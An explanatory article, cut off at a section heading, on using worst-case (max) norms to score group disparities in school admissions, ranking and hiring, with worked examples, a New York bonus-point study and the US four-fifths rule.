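# Worst-case (L-infinity) norms over group disparities in fair ranking and allocation

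## What is a worst-case norm over group disparities?

When a school fills a fixed number of places, a clinic allocates a limited number of specialist appointments, or a search page fills the few positions that most visitors look at, the choice can favour some groups of candidates, such as districts or income bands, over others. A worst-case norm over group disparities scores that unevenness. It measures how far each group's outcome lies from a benchmark and takes the largest of those distances as the score for the whole decision, so good treatment of most groups cannot make up for bad treatment of one.

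Such unevenness can arise without any intention to favour a group. In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) study the allocation of places to the people with the highest predicted benefit. If some patients have fuller medical records than others, a predictor identifies the most urgent cases among them with more confidence, and those cases fill the top of the list. In one simulation, the predicted scores vary more in one group than in the other. When only the top 1% of the population receives the resource, a large majority of the recipients come from the group with the more varied scores.

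### From admissions figures to a disparity vector

Suppose 1,000 pupils from four districts apply for 200 places at a school, and the school admits those with the highest test scores.

| District | Applicants | Admitted | Selection rate | Disparity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 96 | 24% | +4 |
| East | 300 | 66 | 22% | +2 |
| South | 200 | 32 | 16% | −4 |
| West | 100 | 6 | 6% | −14 |
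| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | |

A group here is the set of applicants from one district. The allocation is the rule that decides who gets a place, in this case admission by test score. A group's selection rate is the fraction of its applicants the school admits. The school compares each group's selection rate with a benchmark, which in the table is the overall selection rate of 20%. A group's disparity is its selection rate minus the benchmark.

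If every disparity were zero, the allocation would satisfy demographic parity. *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to the open-source Python library Fairlearn, defines this for yes-or-no decisions as equal selection rates across groups. Other benchmarks are possible, and choosing between them means judging what the groups are owed.

The disparity vector lists each group's disparity. For m groups it is d = (d₁, …, dₘ), and for the school it is d = (4, 2, −4, −14).

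### The L1, L2 and max-norms

Comparing two allocations by their disparity vectors is awkward, because one may be better for South and the other for West. A norm turns the vector into a single number for its size. Three norms are common:

- L1 norm: ‖d‖₁ = |d₁| + … + |dₘ|. For the school, 4 + 2 + 4 + 14 = 24.
- L2 norm: ‖d‖₂ = √(d₁² + … + dₘ²). For the school, √(16 + 4 + 16 + 196) = √232 ≈ 15.2.
- Max-norm: ‖d‖∞ = max |dᵢ|. For the school, 14.

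The max-norm is also called the L-infinity norm because it is the limit of the Lp norms as p grows. *Fairly Extreme* (Sundar, Deka and Bent, 2023), a study of how to spread power cuts fairly among customers, gives the general formula for the Lp norm, which is to raise the absolute value of each entry to the power p, add the results and take the p-th root. As p grows, the largest entry dominates the sum. For the school, p = 4 already gives about 14.05, very close to the maximum of 14.

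The three norms react differently to the same change. Suppose the school moved eight places from South to North. South's rate would fall to 12% and North's would rise to 26%, so the vector would become (6, 2, −8, −14). The L1 norm would rise from 24 to 30 and the L2 norm from 15.2 to 17.3, but the max-norm would stay at 14 because West's disparity would not change. *Towards Standardizing AI Bias Exploration* (2024) lists the maximum among the common ways of reducing group comparisons to one number, and notes that it cannot distinguish two systems with the same worst case. Averages have the opposite weakness of obscuring the worst case. In the original table, the average absolute disparity is 6 points, while West's is 14.

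Norms are only one kind of summary of group disparities. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) uses the term "meta-metric" for any function that takes a vector of group results and returns a measure of how much they vary, such as the mean absolute deviation.

### Penalty and constraint

A score for unevenness affects nobody until it enters the decision, and it can do so in two ways. Write B(f) for the total benefit of an allocation f, and d(f) for its disparity vector. The penalty form is:

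maximise B(f) − λ‖d(f)‖∞

The constraint form is:

maximise B(f) subject to ‖d(f)‖∞ ≤ ε

The number λ is the amount of benefit the school will give up to cut the largest disparity by one point. The number ε is the largest disparity the school will accept for any group. Setting λ to zero, or ε very high, gives the allocation that maximises benefit alone.

The following example illustrates both. The benefit is the number of admitted pupils whom the school expects to finish the course, and the school chooses among four allocations (again with invented figures).

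| Allocation | Admitted (North, East, South, West) | Largest disparity | Expected finishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 96, 66, 32, 6 | 14 | 150 |
| Small shift | 90, 63, 34, 13 | 7 | 147 |
| Large shift | 86, 60, 37, 17 | 3 | 142 |
| Equal rates | 80, 60, 40, 20 | 0 | 140 |

At λ = 0.5, admission by scores alone is worth 150 − 7 = 143 and the small shift is worth 147 − 3.5 = 143.5, so the school chooses the small shift. It would admit by scores alone if λ were below about 0.43, and choose equal rates if λ were above 1. If the school uses a constraint instead, it discards every allocation whose disparity exceeds the cap and chooses the most beneficial of the rest. It then chooses the small shift with a cap of 10 points and the large shift with a cap of 5 points.

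No value of λ selects the large shift, because the large shift beats the small one only when λ exceeds 1.25, and by then equal rates is better than both. The two forms are therefore not always interchangeable, but allowing lotteries removes the difference. If the school used the small shift with probability 3/7 and equal rates with probability 4/7, expected selection rates would be within 3 points of the benchmark and the expected number of finishers would be 143, one more than under the large shift. At λ = 1, this lottery is also among the best choices under the penalty form. However, it stays within 3 points only on average, since the largest disparity on any one draw is either 7 or 0.

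Randomisation of this kind is standard in the technical literature. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, allow a random choice among classifiers because it permits better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. They use the constraint form, with two inequalities for each group that limit how far its selection rate may rise above or fall below the overall rate. If every inequality has the same slack ε, together they are equivalent to ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε. The four districts would need eight inequalities.

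In *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, Singh and Joachims (2019) seek the ranking that is most useful to searchers while keeping disparity in exposure, meaning the attention that ranked items receive, below a limit δ. In practice, they fix λ, the weight of a penalty on disparity, find the best ranking for that weight, and then calculate the corresponding δ. In one of their examples, five male job candidates each have a 0.89 probability of being relevant to an employer, and five female candidates each have 0.88. Sorting by relevance puts all the men above all the women, with little benefit to the employer.

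The penalty form requires the school to decide how many finishers it would give up to reduce the disparity by one percentage point, which few administrators could answer with confidence. A cap is easier to state, since ε is in the same units as the selection rates, but it may be impossible to meet. Sundar and colleagues warn that badly chosen limits on individual power cuts can leave an operator with no feasible solution. The school would have the same problem if it had 205 places and set ε to zero, because West's equal share would be 20.5 pupils, though the penalty form would still return an answer.

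### Distance, gap and level

People use "worst case" to mean the largest distance from a benchmark, the largest gap between any two groups, or the level of the worst-off group. Only the first is the max-norm of the disparity vector. In the original admissions table, West's rate is 14 points below the overall rate, the gap between North and West is 18 points, and West's level is 6%.

Fairlearn has a separate calculation for each. Its "to_overall" option returns the largest distance from the overall value, its "between_groups" option returns the highest group value minus the lowest, and its "group_min" function returns the lowest group value. In a small example from the documentation, the selection rate is 80% for five women and 40% for five men. The overall rate is 60%, so the largest distance is 20 points, the gap is 40 points and the lowest rate is 40%. Reports of "a disparity of 20 points"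 and "a disparity of 40 points" may well describe the same data.

Each group's distance from the overall rate and the gap between the highest and lowest group rates constrain each other. The overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates, so it lies between the highest and the lowest, and no group can be further from it than that gap. Conversely, if every group is within ε of the overall rate, no two groups are more than 2ε apart. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on bias-mitigation methods, gives this factor of two for a software version of the method of Agarwal and colleagues, so a user who enters a bound of 5 points may see gaps of up to 10 points.

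Unlike a disparity, the level of the worst-off group involves no comparison with other groups. Suppose the school doubled its intake and every district's selection rate doubled too. West's applicants would gain, since their rate would rise from 6% to 12%. But West's distance from the overall rate would also double, to 28 points, and the gap between North and West would reach 36 points. The expansion would therefore raise the level of the worst-off group while worsening both measures of disparity. A disparity can also shrink without anyone gaining.

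Maximin is the rule that looks at levels. It chooses the allocation that makes the worst-off group's outcome as high as possible. In symbols, if uᵢ(f) is the outcome of group i, maximin solves:

maximise minᵢ uᵢ(f)

When the outcomes are losses, such as error rates, the same rule minimizes the largest loss and is called minimax. Maximin comes from welfare economics and from the theory of fair division, which studies how to split goods among people with competing claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, John Rawls's 1971 difference principle did much to make economists consider maximin, with its "absolute priority on the worst-off", as well as the sum of everyone's utility.

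*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) applies the rule to prediction models. It seeks the model whose highest group error rate is as low as possible, and contrasts this with the more common aim of making error rates equal. A second version of the problem minimises overall error while keeping every group's error rate at or below a cap γ. This resembles the constraint form above, but γ limits each group's error rate, while ε limits a disparity. If one group has an error rate of 9% and all the others have 1%, the model meets a 10% cap on error rates but fails a 5-point cap on the gap between groups.

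Maximin and minimizing the max-norm often lead to the same allocation when the number of places is fixed, which may be why people confuse them. At the school, the lowest selection rate can never exceed the overall rate of 20%, and it reaches 20% only if all four districts do, so both approaches lead to equal rates. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove a similar result for a richer outcome, the fraction of a group's members who receive the resource and turn out to be the people it was meant for, such as patients who have the disease. If extra places would always improve a group's outcome, and the rule can move places freely between groups, then the maximin allocation gives every group the same outcome.

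The max-norm and minimax also coincide when the entries are losses and the benchmark is zero. In the study by Sundar and colleagues, each entry is the amount of power a customer loses, so the largest entry is both the max-norm and the worst-off customer's loss.

### Shares, and groups that overlap

Disparities can also compare shares. North has 40% of the applicants and 48% of the places, so its disparity is +8 percentage points. The disparities for East, South and West are +3, −4 and −7. The four disparities sum to zero because every applicant belongs to exactly one district, so the districts' shares of applicants add up to 100%, as do their shares of places. Total surpluses therefore equal total shortfalls, and no disparity can exceed half the L1 norm in absolute value.

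North, which has too many places, now has the largest entry instead of West. A disparity in shares equals the disparity in rates multiplied by the group's fraction of the applicants and divided by the overall rate, so a large district counts for more. *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* (2019) makes such weights explicit. Its measure is the largest distance between a group's loss and the population's average loss, after each distance is multiplied by a weight for the group's importance. A school that worries only about shortfalls can set the positive entries to zero before taking the maximum, which would put West first again, at 7 points.

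The zero-sum property no longer holds when the entries represent overlapping attributes. A pupil may have a low family income, a disability, both or neither. In *Explainable Disparity Compensation for Efficient Fair Ranking*, Gale and Marian (2023) define disparity as the average of an attribute among the selected minus its average in the whole population. If 30% of the population and 20% of the selected pupils have a low income, the entry is −0.10, and parity would require moving 10% of the places from other pupils to low-income pupils.

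Gale and Marian calculated this vector for around 80,000 New York City seventh-grade pupils from 2016–17, using a formula that picks the top 5% based on grades and test scores. The entries were −0.252 for low income, −0.106 for English learners, −0.176 for an index of economic need at the pupil's school, and −0.191 for special education. The max-norm is therefore 0.252, and the L2 norm, which they chose to minimise, is 0.377. All four entries are negative, which could not happen if they compared shares of disjoint groups that cover everyone. Pupils who hold more than their share of places, such as those from better-off families, have no entry of their own.

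## How can one fairness score hide a badly treated group?

A fairness score that combines group disparities can be low even when one group is treated very badly. The score may average that group's large disparity with many small ones, multiply each disparity by the group's size, or let surpluses offset shortfalls. Taking the maximum disparity prevents the averaging but only partly protects against the other two problems.

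### Dilution across many groups

Suppose an agency compares m groups and reports their mean absolute disparity:

r = (|d₁| + … + |dₘ|) / m

The absolute disparities add up to rm, and any split of that total among the groups gives the same average. In the extreme case, one group has a disparity of rm and every other group has none.

The root-mean-square disparity gives large entries more influence, because it squares them before averaging:

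r = √((d₁² + … + dₘ²) / m)

If the root-mean-square disparity over m groups is r, the squared disparities add up to r²m, so one group's disparity can be at most √(r²m) = r√m. With 25 groups and r = 0.02, the limit is 0.10 for the root-mean-square and 0.50 for the mean absolute disparity. The agency could truthfully report an average disparity of two points while one group fell 50 points short. With two groups, the limits would be only about 0.03 and 0.04. Dilution is therefore easy to overlook with two groups, and many papers on group fairness assume exactly two, as *De-biasing "bias" measurement* points out.

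Both limits can be reached only if one group deviates while all the others match the benchmark exactly. This is impossible for disjoint groups of equal size when the benchmark is the overall rate, because one group's shortfall must then equal the combined surplus of the others. If one of 25 groups falls short by D, the absolute disparities add up to at least 2D, which lowers the limit on D from 0.50 to 0.25. The root-mean-square limit falls only from 0.10 to 0.098, because a surplus split among 24 groups adds little to the sum of squares.

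*Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) places these averages in one family, the generalised means. A generalised mean is an Lp norm that averages the powers of the entries instead of adding them, so p = 1 gives the mean, p = 2 gives the root-mean-square, and the limit is again the maximum. A generalised mean never falls as p rises. For the four school districts, whose disparities were 4, 2, −4 and −14 points, it rises from 6 to 7.6 to 14. The corresponding norms fall from 24 to 15.2 to 14, because they do not divide by the number of groups. An L2 norm of 0.10 rules out any disparity above 0.10, however many groups there are, but a root-mean-square of 0.10 does not, because dividing by the number of groups dilutes large disparities.

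Averaging at a later step can also hide a badly treated group. When a system sorts people into several categories, such as professions, analysts often combine the results for groups within each category and then combine the categories. Suppose the largest gap between groups is 40 points in one profession and zero in 19 others. Taking the maximum over groups and then the mean over professions gives a score of 2 points. Han and colleagues recommend that researchers state and justify both steps.

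Comparing groups in pairs does not help much either. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2022), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, average the differences in error rates over all pairs of groups, and warn that this average misses extreme unfairness towards one group, especially when there are many groups. If one of m groups differs from the others by D and the others are identical, only m − 1 of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs show a difference, so the average is 2D/m. With 25 groups, a difference of 25 percentage points becomes an average of 2 percentage points.

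They therefore also report the maximum difference and the variance of the differences. They tried all three measures on a model that a health system in the American Midwest had used to predict severe COVID-19, with 3,519 patients in six groups defined by age and race. At a tolerance of 0.1, the average and the maximum indicated unfairness, but the variance did not. The tolerance was looser for the variance because variance is in squared units, so 0.1 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points.

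Overall accuracy is an average, so it can hide poor results for one group. In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) tested software that classifies faces by gender. They grouped photographs by combinations of personal attributes, such as race and age, and conditions, such as lighting and image quality. On one dataset, a model was right 92.34% of the time overall but 65.91% of the time for its worst subgroup.

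### Weighting by group size

Some scores deliberately give small groups less weight. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) calls for parity across a very large collection of subgroups, so that unfairness at the intersections of race, gender and other attributes doesn't go unnoticed. Many of those subgroups are small, and chance alone can produce large disparities in a small sample, so the method multiplies each group's disparity by the group's share of the population before comparing it with a limit. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) observes that this makes the requirement looser for smaller groups.

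An example from Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, shows how loose. Members of a majority group receive a favourable outcome with probability 0.8, and members of a minority with probability 0.1. If the minority makes up a fraction p of the population, the overall rate is 0.8 − 0.7p and the minority falls below it by 0.7(1 − p). Multiplying by p gives a weighted disparity of 0.7p(1 − p):

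| Minority's share of the population | Minority's disparity | Weighted disparity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.063 |
| 1% | 0.693 | 0.007 |

As the minority shrinks, the gap between its rate and the overall rate grows, but the weighted score falls towards zero. Taking the maximum over the two groups makes no difference, because both have the same weighted disparity, 0.7p(1 − p). The max-norm protects a small group only if that group's disparity hasn't already been scaled down.

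Foulds and colleagues acknowledge two reasons to weight by group size. The weights make it possible to prove that results from a sample will carry over to the population, and a utilitarian could defend helping a large group at the expense of smaller ones. But they object that minorities are often the people discrimination hurts most, so a measure meant to protect them should not discount them. On US census data, they found that the weighted score tended to rise with group size, so a small minority will rarely determine the maximum.

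A group's size can also affect the score without an explicit weight. An auditor might compare men with women, then one race with another, and average the two gaps. People who belong to the smaller category on both counts are then pooled into a larger group each time. Wastvedt and colleagues simulated this case by raising the rate at which a model missed high-risk patients in the smallest group and keeping the other groups' rates fixed. The average of the separate comparisons did not reflect the full increase, while an average over all pairs of the four combined groups tracked it more closely.

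### Cancellation of signed gaps

If a score keeps the plus and minus signs of the disparities, surpluses can cancel out shortfalls. For example, the size-weighted average of disparities from the overall rate is always zero. For the four districts it is 0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 − 0.1 × 14 = 0, and it would still be zero if the school admitted nobody from West. Norms avoid this by taking the absolute values of the disparities before combining them.

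*AI Fairness 360* (2018), an open-source toolkit, includes a measure called the average odds difference, which averages two signed gaps between groups. The first is the gap in true positive rates, which for a school would be the fraction of qualified pupils it admits. The second is the gap in false positive rates, the fraction of unqualified pupils it admits. Gaps with opposite signs can cancel to give zero, which, according to the documentation, means equal benefit for both groups.

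Suppose a school admits pupils from two towns at these rates:

| | Riverside | Hillside | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified pupils admitted | 60% | 80% | −20 |
| Unqualified pupils admitted | 30% | 10% | +20 |
| Average of the two gaps | | | 0 |

The average odds difference is the mean of two gaps between groups, one in the selection rate of qualified pupils and one in that of unqualified pupils. If qualified pupils from Riverside are 20 percentage points less likely to be selected than those from Hillside, but unqualified pupils from Riverside are 20 points more likely to be, the gaps cancel and the score is zero. The max-norm takes the larger gap, ignoring its sign, so it is 20 points.

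The max-norm would also fail if the school looked only at selection rates. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) explains why. A group's selection rate is its true positive rate times the fraction of its members who are qualified, plus its false positive rate times the fraction who are not. If half the pupils in each town are qualified, the school admits 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45% of Riverside's pupils and 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45% of Hillside's. Riverside's lower true positive rate is offset by its higher false positive rate, so both towns' disparities from the overall selection rate are already zero before any norm is applied, and every norm of them is zero too.

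Tests of language models have a similar weakness. BBQ tests for social stereotypes, and some of its questions give too little information to answer, so the correct reply is that the answer is unknown. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) calculates the bias score for these questions by multiplying the fraction of replies that name someone anyway by (2s − 1), where s is the fraction of those replies that follow the stereotype. The score is zero for a model that always replies correctly, but also for a model that always guesses and follows the stereotype in half its guesses. The second model might follow the stereotype in all 50 questions about older people and contradict it in all 50 about disabled people. Scoring the two sets separately would give +1 and −1, with a max-norm of 1.

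### One large gap or several small ones

Even when a score uses absolute values and no weights, the choice of norm can decide which group bears a shortfall. Suppose a school system wants low-income pupils, English learners, disabled pupils and pupils from high-poverty schools to hold their population shares of 500 places. These attributes overlap, so one pupil may have several. Two admission rules produce these shortfalls:

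| | Shortfalls for the four attributes | L1 | L2 | Max-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (0.06, 0.06, 0.06, 0.06) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Y | (0.10, 0, 0, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Under Y, low-income pupils are 50 places short and the other three groups have their full shares. Under X, all four groups are 30 places short. Y is better by the L2 norm and X is better by the max-norm. Choosing X over Y gives low-income pupils 20 more places and each of the other groups 30 fewer. Someone who thinks no group should bear all of a system's unfairness would choose X. Someone who wants as many groups as possible to reach parity would choose Y, though low-income families would have good reason to object.

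None of the three norms gives the number of places that would have to be reassigned. Because the attributes overlap, 30 changes could repair X if every new pupil had all four attributes and replaced a pupil who had none. It would take 120 changes if every new pupil had only one. Y needs 50, so X may be easier to repair even though its L1 and L2 norms are larger.

The L2 and L-infinity norms are more likely to disagree about which rule is fairer as the number of attributes grows. If one rule produces a single gap of size D and another produces a gap of size e on each of m attributes, their L2 norms are D and e√m, and their L-infinity norms are D and e. The two norms therefore rank the rules differently whenever D lies between e and e√m. With e = 0.06, that range runs from 0.06 to 0.12 for four attributes and from 0.06 to 0.30 for 25.

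The study of face classification by Aslam and colleagues contains a real case. They retrained a model in several ways to help its weakest subgroups, and two of the methods compare as follows on a dataset called FairFace:

| Training method | Overall accuracy | Standard deviation across subgroups | Worst subgroup's accuracy | Gap between overall and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sampling | 92.24% | 6.48 | 71.74% | 20.50 |
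| Balanced sampling with altered images | 92.72% | 6.12 | 68.57% | 24.15 |

The standard deviation is the root-mean-square distance from the subgroups' mean. The method with altered images is better by that measure and by overall accuracy, but its worst subgroup does about three points worse. The evidence for this ordering is weak because the researchers used one random seed and the worst subgroups may contain only a few dozen photographs.

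The ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm also measures how concentrated a vector's entries are. For any vector with n entries, the L1 norm is at least the L2 norm and at most √n times it. *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) bases a definition of fairness on this inequality, and *A Family of Convex Models to Achieve Fairness through Dispersion Control* (2025) extends it to other Lp norms. In both, equal entries are the fairest case and a single non-zero entry is the least fair. The ratio is 2 for X, the highest possible with four entries, and 1 for Y, the lowest. But the ratio does not depend on the overall size of the entries. Four shortfalls of 0.30 would also have a ratio of 2, so the ratio cannot replace a norm when the entries are shortfalls.

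### Bonus points in New York school admissions

Gale and Marian used their New York City school data to test a way of reducing several overlapping disparities at once. They chose the policy using the 2016–17 records and tested it on the records of around 80,000 more pupils from 2017–18. Their admission score, modelled on the formula real high schools use, weights course grades at 55% and state tests in mathematics and English at 45%.

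The policy adds bonus points to the scores of disadvantaged pupils. An English learner or a pupil in special education receives a fixed number of points. The bonus for economic need is multiplied by an index, between 0 and 1, of need at the pupil's school. A pupil with several disadvantages receives the sum of the bonuses. No bonus may be negative, since families would regard that as a penalty.

Gale and Marian look for the bonuses that minimise the L2 norm of the disparity vector. Standard gradient-based methods do not work, because small increases in a bonus change nothing until one moves a pupil past the cutoff. Their algorithm instead uses the disparity vector itself to adjust the bonuses. It draws a random sample of 500 pupils, adds the current bonuses, selects the top 5% and calculates the disparities. It then raises the bonus of each under-represented group and lowers that of each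 over-represented group, in proportion to the disparity. For example, if low-income pupils are 10 percentage points short and the step size is 0.2, their bonus rises by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

The algorithm repeats this 100 times with a step size of 1 and 100 times with a step size of 0.1. A sample of 500 yields only 25 selected pupils, so one pupil more or less moves an entry by four percentage points. To smooth out this noise, a final stage adapts the step size for each bonus separately, averages the last 100 results and rounds to the nearest half point.

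The resulting bonuses were 1 point for low income, 11.5 for English learners, 12 for economic need at the school and 12 for special education, on a scale of 100. A low-income pupil in special education, at a school where three-quarters of pupils are in need, would receive 1 + 12 + 9 = 22 points. The low-income bonus is small, possibly because the school index already captures much of the same disadvantage. The disparities before and after were:

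| | Low income | English learners | School need | Special education | L2 norm | Max-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17, before | −0.252 | −0.106 | −0.176 | −0.191 | 0.377 | 0.252 |
| 2016–17, after | −0.018 | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.014 | 0.023 | 0.018 |
| 2017–18, before | −0.240 | −0.105 | −0.179 | −0.191 | 0.370 | 0.240 |
| 2017–18, after | −0.010 | −0.017 | 0.005 | −0.028 | 0.034 | 0.028 |

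In the test year, the max-norm fell from 0.240 to 0.028, although the algorithm was not designed to minimise it. Each step pushes every entry towards zero, and a vector of zeros minimises every norm. The choice between L2 and the max-norm would matter more if something kept the entries away from zero, such as a low ceiling on the bonuses. Without the algorithm's final stage, the max-norm in the test year fell only to 0.052, and low-income pupils were over-represented by 5.2 points.

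Gale and Marian measured how far the new ranking departed from the original using normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which gives more weight to positions near the top and equals 1 when the ranking has not changed. It was 0.957 for the top 5%. This measures how closely the new order follows the old scores, not whether the newly admitted pupils would do less well at the school. Officials who found the change too large could scale the bonuses down, and bonuses half the size removed about half the disparity.

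Bonuses that officials choose by judgement can far overshoot their target. In Paris, one school with a target of 40% low-income pupils ended up with 83%, a disparity of +0.43. A school might also keep its bonuses secret. *Explaining Rankings with Hidden Group Bonuses* (2026) studies how to work backwards from a published ranking to a scoring formula and bonuses that could have produced it.

Gale and Marian also compared their algorithm with Multinomial FA\*IR, which re-orders a finished ranking to guarantee representation. That method was too slow for the whole city, so they used a single district of 2,500 pupils and three attributes:

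| | Low income | English learners | Special education | L2 norm, recomputed | Max-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −0.262 | −0.036 | −0.179 | 0.319 | 0.262 |
| Bonus points | 0.009 | −0.011 | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| Multinomial FA\*IR | −0.084 | −0.036 | −0.052 | 0.105 | 0.084 |

The published norm of 0.007 for the bonus points must be wrong, because an L2 norm is never smaller than the largest entry, here 0.011. The entries give √(0.009² + 0.011² + 0.001²) ≈ 0.014, which still leaves bonus points well ahead.

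Multinomial FA\*IR reduced both the L2 norm and the max-norm by about two-thirds, but the disparity for English learners did not change. The method handles only groups that do not overlap, so Gale and Marian had given it the three most under-represented combinations of attributes, and English learners as a whole were not among its targets.

### How a small group's exclusion can look minor

A disparity of −0.036 for English learners is close to the worst possible in this district, although the number looks small. English learners make up only about 4% of the district's pupils, according to Gale and Marian's earlier study of the same school records, *Explaining Monotonic Ranking Functions*. A group's share of the places cannot fall below zero, so its shortfall in percentage points cannot exceed its share of the population. Here the shortfall is 3.6 points, and the maximum is about 4.

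The same is true of the whole city, where about 11% of pupils are English learners and about 70% have low incomes. Applying these shares to the 2016–17 disparities, with 4,000 places for 80,000 pupils, gives the following estimates:

| | Low income | English learners |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | −0.252 | −0.106 |
| Share of the population | 70% | 11% |
| Share of those selected | 44.8% | 0.4% |
| Places at parity | 2,800 | 440 |
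| Places received | about 1,790 | about 16 |
| Selection rate (5% overall) | 3.2% | 0.2% |

Because the population shares are rounded, the true number of English learners selected could be anywhere from none to about 35. Either way, the formula excludes almost all of them, while low-income pupils have roughly two-thirds of the average chance. The earlier study also found that schools using such formulas select "little to no" English learners. In that study, under the same weighting of grades and tests, the disparity for English learners had already reached its limit and was −0.107 whether the school took the top 5% or the top 0.5% of the city, while the disparity for low-income pupils grew from −0.313 to −0.354.

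Low-income pupils have the largest disparity, so a school trying to reduce the max-norm would work on low income first, then special education, then economic need. It would have no reason to admit more English learners until all three disparities had fallen below 0.106. If the city instead capped every disparity at 12 points, a school could reject every English learner and still comply.

Measuring disparities in shares also weights groups by size, so a large group counts for more than a small one even though nobody chose a weight.

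Gale and Marian defend percentage points, arguing that they reflect how many pupils a disparity affects and that the main alternative, the ratio of the selection rate inside a group to the rate outside it, overstates bias against small groups. There is some support for their argument here, since low-income pupils are about 1,000 places short and English learners about 420. But low-income pupils still hold nearly 1,800 places, while English learners hold about 16. The max-norm will put English learners first only if the unit of measurement compares a group's places with its size.

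## What should be measured for each group before taking the maximum?

Taking the maximum means comparing groups with one another, so which group counts as worst off can depend on the unit of measurement. This is the case for low-income pupils and English learners in New York.

The main candidates are listed below. For decisions about places, sᵢ is group i's selection rate and b is the benchmark rate. For predictions, Rᵢ(f) is group i's average loss, such as squared error, under a model f. The baseline f₀ is a simple default model, and fᵢ* is the best model for group i.

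| Measure | Formula for group i | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall in percentage points | b − sᵢ | Largest |
| Ratio of selection rates | sᵢ / maxⱼ sⱼ | Smallest |
| Loss | Rᵢ(f) | Largest |
| Improvement over a baseline | Rᵢ(f₀) − Rᵢ(f) | Smallest |
| Regret | Rᵢ(f) − Rᵢ(fᵢ*) | Largest |
| Relative improvement | (Rᵢ(f₀) − Rᵢ(f)) / (Rᵢ(f₀) − Rᵢ(fᵢ*)) | Smallest |

### Percentage points and ratios

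Suppose one school admits two groups at rates of 90% and 80%, and another admits them at 11% and 1%. The gap is 10 points at both schools, but at the second, one group is eleven times as likely to be admitted as the other. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.89 at the first school and 0.09 at the second.

Ratios also have a weakness, because they depend on whether one counts acceptances or rejections. The first school rejects 10% and 20% of the two groups, a ratio of 0.5, and the second rejects 89% and 99%, a ratio of 0.90. The first school is therefore more unequal when one compares rejection rates. Each school's gap in percentage points is the same for acceptances and rejections.

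### The four-fifths rule

US employment regulators have used a worst-group ratio test since the 1970s. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), adopted it jointly with three other federal bodies in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If the selection rate of any race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the rate of the group with the highest rate, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. A procedure passes if:

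minᵢ sᵢ / maxⱼ sⱼ ≥ 0.8

The four-fifths rule caps the largest gap between any two groups' log selection rates at log 1.25, or about 0.22. In percentage points, the largest gap allowed is a fifth of the highest group's selection rate, which is 20 points if an employer hires everyone in that group and 1 point if it hires 5% of them.

The four school districts show how strict this test can be. If the school admits by scores alone, West's admission rate is 6% and North's is 24%, a ratio of 0.25. The "large shift" brings every district within 3 points of the benchmark, but the ratio is then 17/21.5 = 0.79, so the school would still fail. Moving one place from North to West would raise the ratio to 0.85.

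The guidelines allow for such cases. A ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made a group's applicants atypical. A ratio above 0.8 may still count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying. The agencies first check the result of the whole selection process, called the "bottom line", and usually do not examine the separate stages if it shows no adverse impact. They can therefore miss a test that disadvantages one group if a later interview favours that group.

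A procedure that fails the test may still be lawful. The guidelines treat adverse impact as discrimination unless the employer has validated the procedure, for example by showing that its scores predict job performance. In practice, an employer has to justify a procedure whose ratio falls below 0.8, whereas an allocation that exceeds the cap ε in a constraint is not allowed at all.

The rule's future was uncertain in 2026. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), issued on 9 June by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, acknowledged that the guidelines were still in effect but concluded that they were unconstitutional. Its main argument is that liability for unequal outcomes, regardless of intent, pushes employers to make decisions by race. The opinion cites New Haven's fire department, which had to either keep the results of a promotion exam on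 which white firefighters did better and risk a lawsuit, or discard them because of race. This objection applies to any score built from racial selection rates, whichever norm combines them.

In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the law on unequal outcomes. Burrows argues that the law tests whether a screening tool measures what the job requires, and that it is one of the few existing checks on AI systems that reject qualified applicants for reasons nobody can explain. On this view, the aim is not to make the ratios equal, but a low ratio is a reason to examine the tool.

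The EEOC plans to rescind the interpretive part of the guidelines. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), published in July, reports that the agency projected a final rule for November 2026, effective January 2027, though such dates often slip. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Rescission would not bind the other agencies that apply the guidelines. It also would not change Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, so private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate impact claims. Employers would lose the official method for showing that a procedure is justified.

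### Shortfalls and surpluses

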